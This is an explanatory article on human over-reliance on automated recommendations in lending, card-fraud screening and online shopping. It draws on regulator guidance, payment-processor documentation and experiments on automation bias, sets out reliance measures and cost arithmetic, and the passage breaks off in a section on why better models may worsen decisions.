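# Over-reliance on automated recommendations in credit, fraud detection and consumer choice

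## How an automated recommendation becomes a decision

Over-reliance on automated recommendations happens when people accept an incorrect recommendation from a computer model. For example, a bank analyst approves a loan because the credit model favours it, and the borrower never repays. Or a fraud reviewer cancels an honest customer's order because the software gave it a high risk score. Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people reject a correct recommendation. A recommendation can be any score, label, ranking or piece of advice that a model produces for a person to act on, such as a three-digit credit score or the order of products on a search page.

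### A loan application

Suppose someone applies for a credit card. The bank takes facts from the application, such as income, length of employment and time at the current address. It also buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of how people have borrowed and repaid. A model turns this information into a credit score, which ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. The best-known American scores come from the company Fair Isaac and run from 300 to 850. They rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their payments in the next 24 months, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024). This is a chapter of the manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, wrote for its examiners in 2007 and still posts.

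A credit score ranks customers by risk, but the bank has to work out from its own past customers what share at each score went bad. The answer can differ a lot from the bureau's general chart. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which the chart predicts one bad account in 20 while the bank is seeing five in 20. Faulty input data can also distort the score. If a lender does not report a customer's credit limit, the scoring model may substitute the customer's highest past balance, which makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit than is true and lowers the score. A recommendation can therefore be wrong before anyone at the bank has looked at it, and staff cannot detect the error from the score alone.

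Next the bank chooses a cut-off score, below which it will not lend. Managers weigh the revenue from approving more applicants against the cost of the extra bad accounts, so two banks with the same model can make different decisions on the same score. Some banks automatically approve applications above one score, automatically decline those below another, and send the rest to a person.

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a German institute for internet and society, describes how German banks turn a model's output into a lending decision. The output is a traffic light, with green for approval and red for rejection. Front-desk staff can see the score but have no authority to change a clear result. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who reviews the file and decides. One bank adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no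 chance of a mortgage until a caseworker said their situation was understandable and the adviser should process the application manually. HIIG found that most of these systems still run on fixed if-then rules and make little use of machine learning.

An override is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) distinguishes low-side overrides, where the bank approves an applicant who fell short of the system's criteria, from high-side overrides, where it declines an applicant who met them. The FDIC is wary of both. Where a scoring system predicts losses well, its examiners should expect managers to override it "with considerable caution", and the manual equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score at all. The FDIC also wants banks to track how the overridden accounts perform, presumably because a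 count of overrides does not show which were corrections and which were mistakes. In a bank that scrutinizes overrides this way, an analyst has a reason to follow the score whether or not it is right.

### A card payment

A card payment follows the same path much faster. When a customer enters a card number in an online shop, the shop's payment processor computes a fraud score, which ranks transactions by their estimated chance of being fraudulent. *Transaction risk prevention*, part of the documentation of Stripe, a large payment processor, describes a score from 0 to 99 that draws on hundreds of risk factors and on data from other businesses in Stripe's network. By default, Stripe treats a score of 75 or more as high risk and blocks the payment. Payments scoring from 65 to 74 are classed as elevated risk and go through, but merchants whose plan includes a review queue can examine them there.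 Payments with lower scores go through as normal risk, although Stripe warns merchants that they can still be fraudulent.

The merchant decides how to trade fraud against lost sales. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes three options, from "maximize protection" to "maximize revenue". Stripe uses the last four months of payments to project how much fraud each option would stop and how many payments the merchant would accept. These options rely on newer, separate models, and Stripe is retiring the rule that blocks payments based on the single risk score. Under either system, a stricter threshold stops more fraud but turns away more honest customers. A merchant who recognises a blocked customer as legitimate can add that person to an allow list, but this only helps with future payments because Stripe does not retry the blocked one.

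When a loan application or payment falls in an automatic range, no reviewer decides the case. The people who set the threshold have already accepted the model's recommendation for every case on that side of it. Over-reliance can therefore occur in a single case, when a reviewer follows a bad score, or across an institution, when managers use a score to automate decisions without checking whether it still works. Over-reliance across an institution can affect many more cases. The FDIC warns that if a model wrongly rates a certain score as safe and a bank lends to everyone who has it, the bank could end up with a sizeable portfolio of accounts that are far riskier than it planned for.

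### A shopping search

When someone types "coffee grinder" into Amazon, a recommender system (software that selects or orders products or content for a particular user) produces a page of products, not a decision to approve or decline something. The system can use the shopper's own record as well as the query. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), filed under the EU's Digital Markets Act, gives the example of a customer who has consented to data sharing and may then see recommendations in the store that draw on their viewing history at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service.

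Payment also affects which products appear on the page, because brands bid for advertising places alongside the results for a keyword. The FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, sued Amazon in August 2026 together with 22 states, alleging that it had secretly inflated the prices that advertisers paid in these auctions. Amazon replies that it puts relevance ahead of the bid alone, and that roughly 92% of the ads it places do not go to the highest bidder. Neither side disputes that some products appear because a seller paid, but the suit is about what advertisers paid and does not settle whether shoppers bought the wrong things.

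Amazon also selects on the product's own page, where it uses the "buy box" to direct sales. In The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023), a coffee equipment seller said that sponsored results increasingly dominate the top of the search page, and that Amazon had locked him out of the buy box for one of his products.

A product's rank filters options for a shopper roughly as a cut-off score filters applicants for a lender. A grinder on the fifth page is still for sale, but a shopper who stops after the first screen never compares it with anything. Unlike a loan applicant, the shopper makes the final choice and can keep scrolling.

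### Who decides and who pays

The loan analyst and the merchant's fraud reviewer have the final say on someone else's case, usually with someone else's money. If they let through a bad loan or a fraudulent payment (a wrong approval), the business they work for normally bears the loss. Stripe tells merchants that they are ultimately responsible for the payments they accept, including those that turn out to be fraudulent. But if a payment passes 3D Secure, a check in which the customer's bank authenticates the buyer, liability for fraud typically shifts from the merchant to the card issuer.

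People who never saw a score also bear some of the loss. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant* report, merchants absorbed 49.9% of the debit card fraud losses that larger US issuers recorded in 2023, issuers absorbed 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. The cardholders' share had been under 2% in 2011. In a February 2026 update, the Kansas City Fed found that cardholders' losses were rising relative to the value of transactions, both in shops and online. These figures cover all recorded fraud, whether or not anyone reviewed the payment, so they don't measure how much of the loss careless reviewing caused.

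A shopper who buys the top-listed grinder or a saver who follows an app's investment suggestion is in a different position, because they make the decision about their own money and bear any loss themselves. They often don't notice the loss, since a person who overpays may never learn that a better product was further down the list. Wrong recommendations are also harder to define here, because tastes differ. A recommendation is clearly wrong if it favors a dominated option, a product that is no better than another on any attribute and worse on at least one. Consumers in the EU can find out in general terms what drives a ranking, because the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

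Loan applicants and customers whose card payments fail are affected by decisions that others make, and have no recommendation of their own to accept or refuse. When a good loan or an honest payment is wrongly rejected, they go without the loan or the purchase, while the lender loses interest or the merchant loses a sale. The lender rarely discovers its mistake, because an applicant it turned down never gets the chance to repay. HIIG reports that consumers often have little idea why a bank decided as it did, and Gsenger and Strle (2021), in *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion*, a review of research on attitudes to algorithmic decisions, add that customers can hardly object to a credit score. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that automation bias has harmed innocent bystanders as well as users, in cases ranging from false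 legal accusations to death.

### Errors and tendencies

Researchers can measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they do not. These are errors, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in the people who make them. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

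The error of over-reliance and the tendency toward automation bias often occur together, but each can occur without the other. An analyst who approves every favourable recommendation without checking it shows automation bias, even on a day when all the recommendations are right. Another analyst may read the whole file, find nothing wrong and follow a recommendation to approve a loan that then fails. This is over-reliance even though the analyst checked. Telling people to check more would help the first analyst but do little for the second, who needs better information or a better model.

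Terminology varies across the literature. Gsenger and Strle also use the older terms "misuse" for inappropriate reliance on automation and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. They distinguish automation bias from automation complacency, the poor monitoring that lets an operator miss a malfunction. The researchers who established automation bias as a subject of study in the 1990s had used the term for both missing problems and following bad advice.

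### The cockpit experiments

Computers in airliners had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, wanted to know whether aids built to reduce human error were creating new kinds of it. They described two. In a commission error, a person follows an automated prompt without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

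Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They all used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Six of the aid's prompts contradicted the other instruments, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. When the aid failed to announce an event, they missed it far more often than the students without an aid did. Yet they performed better overall, because the aid was usually right and helped them catch events that the other group overlooked.

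Professionals made these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested working pilots on simulated flights, in airline-type cockpits, that gave them opportunities to make both errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that when the warning system falsely announced an engine fire in trials, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Faulty memory may explain some of the gap between what the pilots did and what they said, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.

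Both errors have counterparts in finance. An analyst makes the first by approving a loan because the system recommends it, despite contrary evidence in the file. A fraud reviewer makes the second by looking only at flagged payments and missing a stolen card among the rest. The comparison is limited because the students had gauges that were always right and could be read at a glance. A loan analyst has no instrument that shows whether an applicant will repay, so checking a recommendation takes longer and may be inconclusive. Gsenger and Strle reviewed the field in 2021, found little research on these tendencies in credit scoring, and had to apply findings from other settings.

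## Measuring over-reliance and its cost

Suppose a model recommends yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A reviewer sees each recommendation and makes the final decision, accepting 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The reviewer's over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

A reviewer who follows 70% of a model's wrong recommendations can still make more correct decisions than someone who follows the model every time. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, the reviewer might accept 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 6 of the 20 wrong ones. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right one, so the reviewer makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, compared with 80 for the model alone.

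### How a reviewer who over-relies can still help

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) set out the arithmetic behind this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. The pair's accuracy equals the model's accuracy, plus the overrides that fix a mistake, minus those that create one. In this example, that is 80 + 6 − 4 = 82. Accepting a wrong recommendation adds no new mistake, so over-reliance alone can't take the pair below the model's accuracy, but wrong overrides can. With this model, a reviewer who overrides more than 40 recommendations will do worse than the model, because at most 20 of those overrides can be right.

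The acceptance rate tells us little by itself. This reviewer accepted 90 recommendations, which is compatible with any accuracy from 70% (if all ten overrides were mistakes) to 90% (if all ten were corrections). Someone who could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and accepted 90 of them at random, would expect to score:

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

The reviewer's 82% therefore reflects some ability to pick out the bad recommendations, even though most of them got through.

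Accuracy alone can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine reviewers who accept half of a model's recommendations at random and score 50%. One screen design makes them accept only 30%, another makes them accept 90%, and both raise their accuracy to 60%. If the model is right 70% of the time, reviewers using the first design accept only correct recommendations, but they also reject 40 correct ones out of every 100 they review. With the second design, every override is a mistake. A bank that tracked only accuracy would rate the two designs equally.

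Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for accepting a larger share of recommendations than the model gets right. By that standard, if the model is right on 80 of 100 recommendations, a reviewer who accepts exactly 80 relies on it the right amount. But if the reviewer picked those 80 at random, they would include about 16 of the model's 20 mistakes. Counting the wrong recommendations that people follow reveals this problem.

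### Errors that people would have made anyway

People may have made some of the 14 errors behind the 70% figure even without the model's advice, because some cases are hard. To find out how many errors the advice added, researchers need a control group that decides the same cases without it. If the control group gets 8 of the 20 cases wrong, the advice added 6 errors.

A control group also shows how many errors the advice prevented. Suppose unaided people get 20 of the other 80 cases wrong, where the reviewer with the model got 4 wrong. The advice then prevented 16 errors and added 6, raising accuracy from 72% to 82%. Skitka's flight simulator experiment included an unaided group.

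Many experiments lack a control group that decides without the recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend, with help from models that were right 76% and 62% of the time, respectively. All three groups saw the model's recommendation, but they differed in whether and how they also saw a commentary on it by the language model GPT-4. Researchers can use this design to compare ways of presenting a recommendation, but they can't use it to separate the errors the recommendation caused from those people would have made alone.

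Even with a control group, researchers learn only an average and can't say which of the reviewer's 14 errors came from the model. The two-stage design comes closer to identifying them by having each person decide, see the recommendation, and then decide again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, reports two measures from this design. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the model's answer. Agreement is the weaker measure because it includes decisions where the person already agreed with the model and had no need to rely on it.

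*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that take account of whether the model was right. Both use cases where the person's initial answer differed from the model's. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the model's answer when they were initially wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer when they were initially right and the model was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

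Researchers do not agree on which of these numbers measures over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used a simple method that scored people on right and wrong recommendations, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, and two used a third scheme. When a person starts with the same wrong answer as the model and ends with a wrong answer, the simple method counts a case of over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' method leaves the case out. In another formula, from the review's appendix, over-reliance is the number of right answers that advice overturned divided by the number of cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

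These choices matter a lot. Suppose the reviewer's first answers match those of the unaided group, and the reviewer changes an answer only to agree with the model. The reviewer then initially disagrees with the model in 32 cases, of which the model is right in 20 and wrong in 12. The reviewer switches to the model's answer in 16 of the 20 and in 6 of the 12.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
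| Over-reliance: share of wrong recommendations the reviewer follows | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Share of right first answers that wrong advice overturns | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| Over-reliance by the formula in Raees and Papangelis | 6 / 32 | 19% |
| Under-reliance: share of right recommendations the reviewer rejects | 4 / 80 | 5% |
| Share of wrong first answers that right advice fails to correct | 4 / 20 | 20% |
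| Agreement fraction | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 22 / 32 | 69% |

So a paper could report the same person's over-reliance as 70%, 50% or 19% depending on the denominator, and anyone comparing two studies has to check first which denominator each one used.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right on exactly half. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's right answer 30% of the time, and people whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 72% of the time. This looks like far more under-reliance than over-reliance, and the researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise bad advice.

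A simpler explanation is that people rarely changed their minds. They kept their first answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right and 72% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the model, kept their first answer 61% of the time when the advice was right and 69% of the time when it was wrong, so they may have been slightly better at telling the two apart. The result also depends on the choice of cases, because people have little reason to defer to a model that is wrong half the time. However, nobody told the participants how accurate the model was.

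Reporting only how often people switch to right advice, or only how often they resist wrong advice, can make a change look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to switch to right advice than people who saw explanations based on the model's inputs alone. They were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Both effects were uncertain in size, with estimates from under 1% to about 33% for the gain and from 1% to about 25% for the loss.

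The two-stage design has become standard, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments. Its main weakness is that it changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody decides independently before seeing the model's output. A bank's risk analyst, for example, typically opens a file that the system has already marked yellow. If committing to an answer first makes people harder to sway, two-stage experiments would understate over-reliance at work. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, not analysts.

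### Advice in the form of a number

Credit and fraud models often produce a probability or a score, and a person can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst puts an applicant's chance of default at 10%, the model estimates 20%, and the analyst settles on 16%. The analyst has moved 6 of the 10 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the model, and 1 means the analyst adopted its estimate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this is the only common measure that extends to numerical estimates.

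The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every analyst moved halfway to the model's estimate, or that half copied it and the other half ignored it. The weight also doesn't measure whether moving made the estimate more accurate. If the true risk was 8%, the analyst who moved from 10% to 16% ended up further from it.

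### Measuring the loss

All of these measures count accepting a wrong recommendation as a mistake, but people have to decide before they know the outcome. If a model is right 95% of the time and nothing in the file suggests an error, accepting its recommendation is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that judging people by hindsight leads to contradictions. When a person working with a model does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, it seems the person should have followed the model more. Yet most of the errors often come from accepting the model's mistakes, which suggests following it less.

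Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and can choose between the person's own answer and the model's. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when the two differ. Then they calculate four payoffs:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the model or always following the person.
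- The benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the model exactly as often as the real person did.
- The actual payoff is what the real person earned.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining a person with a model could add to the payoff. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of that gap. *Reliance loss* is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and comes from following the model too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* is the constrained benchmark minus the actual payoff, and comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

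Suppose the reviewer above earns one point per right decision. Following the model every time would earn 80 and keeping the reviewer's own first answers would earn 72, so the baseline is the higher of these, 80. An ideal decision-maker who resolved all 32 disagreements correctly would earn 92, because the reviewer and the model are both wrong in the other 8 cases. The reviewer sided with the model in 22 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to side with the model 22 times would accept the 20 good recommendations and 2 bad ones, earning 90. The reviewer actually earned 82.

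Reliance loss = (92 − 90) / 12 = 17%

Discrimination loss = (90 − 82) / 12 = 67%

So the reviewer lost 2 right decisions by accepting slightly too many recommendations and 8 by accepting the wrong ones. A warning to trust the model less would address only the smaller problem. The figure of 92 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the file always contains enough information to settle a disagreement. Guo and colleagues use this kind of limit in their main results, and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

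Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people over-rely on the model. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the model more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They suggest that explanations should help people see where a model tends to fail instead of adjusting their overall trust in it.

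The other two reanalyses raise concerns about experimental design. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants as well, so the study was unlikely to find people improving on the model. Fogliato and colleagues had compared people who predicted a defendant's risk of re-arrest before seeing the model's prediction with people who saw it from the start, and found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first were closer to the right overall level of reliance on the model but slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. This is some evidence that answering first changes how people use the model.

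The method requires a record of what the person would have decided alone, which few companies have. It also covers only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a loan analyst who can also ask for more documents or offer a smaller loan.

Questionnaires may be a poor substitute for observing how people use a system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system tended to agree with it more, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed. People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust, or not rely on a source they trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

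Over-reliance is harder to measure with chatbots than with scoring models. An answer can be partly right, and a user may accept the argument but reject the conclusion, or be influenced gradually over many turns. Ibrahim and colleagues propose recording whether users verify what they read, for example by clicking on sources, and running controlled studies with planted errors. If users relied heavily on answers they rarely checked, that would be a warning sign even when the answers happened to be right.

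### Is a bad recommendation easy to reject?

Over-reliance can be hard to avoid, even though refusing a recommendation can take one click and accepting a bad one can cost thousands of dollars. Before refusing, the reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, which means reading the file, forming a view and comparing it with the model's recommendation.

People often fail to override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who received wrong advice correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants would presumably have got some of the other cases wrong on their own, but the figures should still be much higher if rejecting bad advice were easy. The 72% in the hotel review experiment is weak evidence to the contrary, because those participants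 had already worked out the right answer before they received the advice, and they resisted good advice almost as often.

Over-reliance is only sometimes the expensive error, because its cost depends on what the model recommended. Suppose a lender loses $6,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $500 when a borrower repays. A wrong approval then costs 12 times as much as a wrong rejection, and over-reliance can lead to either.

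| Model recommends | Reviewer's error | Result | Cost to lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Over-reliance | Wrong approval | $6,000 |
| Approve | Under-reliance | Wrong rejection | $500 |
| Reject | Over-reliance | Wrong rejection | $500 |
| Reject | Under-reliance | Wrong approval | $6,000 |

If the reviewer's 14 errors of over-reliance were all good applicants rejected on the model's advice, they cost the lender $7,000. If the 4 errors of under-reliance were all bad applicants approved against the model's advice, they cost $24,000. In that case, under-reliance costs more than three times as much as over-reliance, even though its error rate is 5% rather than 70%. Some fraud researchers score reviewers directly in dollars for this reason. Lending studies have found that lenders also lose money by ignoring good models.

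### When checking pays

The same figures can show whether it is worth paying people to check a model's approvals. Suppose the model recommends approving 1,000 loans, and 5% of the borrowers will default. Each check costs $20 of an analyst's time. The analyst catches 40% of the bad loans but also refuses 3% of the good ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| | No checks | Every loan checked |
|---|---|---|
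| Good loans made | 950 | 921.5 |
| Earnings from good loans | $475,000 | $460,750 |
| Bad loans made | 50 | 30 |
| Losses from bad loans | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost of checks | $0 | $20,000 |
| Profit | $175,000 | $260,750 |

In this example, checking adds $85,750 in value, so the analysts are well worth employing. They still accept 60% of the wrong recommendations, which is severe over-reliance by the usual measure.

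They would not be worth employing if bad loans were rare enough. Let *p* be the share of borrowers who will default. On an average loan, a check saves 0.40 × $6,000 × *p* by catching bad loans, and loses 0.03 × $500 × (1 − *p*) by turning away good ones. It also costs $20. Checking breaks even when these cancel out:

2,400*p* − 15(1 − *p*) − 20 = 0

2,415*p* = 35

*p* ≈ 1.45%

When the default rate is below about 1.45%, checking every loan loses money. The lender would not gain by paying for closer reading of such a portfolio, even though an analyst who accepts everything in it may look negligent.

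The break-even default rate depends heavily on what share of bad loans the checks catch. If they caught only 10%, the break-even rate would rise to about 5.7%, and checking the original portfolio would lose money. With defaults at 5%, the checks must catch at least 11.4% of bad loans to cover their cost. A reviewer who clicks through the files without reading them catches fewer than that, so the lender pays for the reviewer's time and still bears the losses from the defaults.

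A lender can do better by choosing which loans to check. Suppose the 1,000 loans consist of two groups, 800 with a default rate of 1% and 200 with a rate of 21%, so the overall rate is still 5%. Checking the riskier 200 adds $94,430 to profit, while checking the other 800 loses $8,680. Sending only the yellow cases to an analyst follows the same logic. It works as long as the model sorts the loans correctly. If the model has put a set of risky borrowers in the safe group, the failure the FDIC warns about, nobody will look at them until they default. Checking a few supposedly safe loans at random would lose a little money on average but could reveal the problem.

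The calculation also leaves out what applicants lose when they are refused loans they would have repaid. The checks refuse 48.5 people on average, and 28.5 of them, or 59%, would have repaid. The refusals still make sense for the lender, because a loan stops being profitable once the chance of default passes about 7.7%, and 41% of this group would have defaulted. The lender gives up $14,250 on the good borrowers it turns away.

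In practice a lender would struggle to work out the 40% and the 3%, because it can't observe which refused applicants would have defaulted. It could estimate both by leaving a random sample of the model's approvals unchecked. If 5% of the unchecked loans default, it can expect 50 bad borrowers in every 1,000 approvals. If analysts check 1,000 approvals and only 30 of the loans they let through default, they must have caught about 20 bad borrowers, and the other applicants they refused would have repaid.

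## Why people accept recommendations they should reject

A reviewer can accept a bad recommendation without looking at the evidence against it, or look at the evidence and accept the recommendation anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of high-stakes decisions, calls these weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, an analyst approves a loan without opening the applicant's bank statements. In the strong form, the analyst opens them, notices that the applicant's salary stopped three months ago, and still approves the loan because the score is high.

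Wrong recommendations cause some mistakes that people would not have made on their own. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who saw a model's suggestions made more mistakes on the questions the model got wrong than a control group who saw none.

### Saved effort

Disagreeing with a recommendation often takes more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work. They asked 2,784 online participants to look at tables from company reports and judge whether an "AI" had picked the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Half the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

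Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer of the wrong suggestions but also fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for the other group). The extra work made people more reluctant to reject any suggestion, without making them worse at telling good suggestions from bad. A lender could still lose money from such a change, because a wrong approval usually costs much more than a wrong rejection.

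Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. This suggests that laziness doesn't explain most of the missed errors. Similarly, a loan analyst might spot a misplaced digit in an applicant's income but miss that the figure includes a one-off bonus the bank's rules exclude.

### Belief that the model knows more

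People give advice more weight when they think a computer produced it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they were told it came from earlier participants. The same thing happened when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive.

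The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so deferring to the estimate was a good idea. The experiment therefore shows that the label increases deference, but not that the deference does harm. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, describes a trust game that is a better test of harm. Participants saw another player's past decisions, then decided whether to cooperate financially with that player. They relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI than on advice from a human expert, even when the AI-labelled advice contradicted the player's past decisions. This resembles the strong form of automation bias.

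Moderate knowledge of AI may make over-reliance worse. Romeo and Conti report a study in which people with moderate knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on AI. Those who knew least tended to avoid it, and those who knew most were the best calibrated.

### Doubt about one's own judgement

People deciding whether to follow a model have to compare its judgment with their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people forecast how well business school students had performed, then choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. In one study, they randomly assigned some participants to earn money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others to face stricter rules.

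Under the lenient rule, participants rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 under the stricter rules, and they were less likely to choose the model. Their confidence in the model hardly differed. So making a task feel easier can make people defer less to a model without much changing their opinion of it. Deferring less was a mistake in this study, because the model was more accurate than the participants. Unless people are also good at the task, self-confidence makes them resist good advice as well as bad.

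Experienced professionals resist bad advice better than less experienced ones, but they still accept too much of it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from about 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

### Time pressure and fatigue

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with a model's estimate. They had to hurry on half of the images each time. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time, and hurrying did not make this more frequent. But when short of time, the experts relied more on the model and made larger errors when its estimate was wrong.

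Other experiments had the opposite result. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the model's, possibly because considering advice takes time and a hurried person may keep their first answer. It may also matter whether people have the time before or after they see the advice. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who had longer to study a case before seeing the advice trusted themselves more, while those who had less time afterwards stayed closer to the advice. A fraud reviewer who opens a case with the score already on the screen has no time to study the case before seeing the score.

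There is less evidence here on fatigue. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had recruiters assess job applications for about an hour. The recruiters spent less time on the later ones, but their accuracy did not fall. An hour may be too short to reveal the kind of fatigue researchers have looked for among loan officers.

### The cost of disagreeing

Employers often ask for a reason when someone overrides a model, but rarely when someone agrees with it. Suppose an analyst approves a loan that the model recommended rejecting, and the borrower defaults. The bank has a loss and a record of who overrode the model. If the model had recommended approval, the analyst could have blamed the score. If the analyst instead rejects an applicant the model recommended approving, nobody will find out whether that applicant would have repaid. An analyst who fears blame therefore has the most reason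 to follow the model when it recommends rejection, even when the recommendation is wrong.

Beck and colleagues' experiment is the closest evidence here that such effort matters, since entering a correction is a little like writing a justification. Rewards for accuracy seem to have less effect. The same researchers offered half their participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people often followed wrong advice whether the stakes were high or low. Higher stakes had no significant effect, and the trend was towards more deference. When a decision matters more, people may think harder, but following the model may also seem safer.

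Warnings may work better than appeals to responsibility. Romeo and Conti review an experiment in which people selected job candidates with the help of AI recommendations. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, but stressing that they were responsible for the decision had no significant effect.

### How a better model can produce worse decisions

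All these causes could get stronger as models improve, because checking a model that is nearly always right rarely changes the decision. Dell'Acqua expressed this idea in a mathematical model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good.

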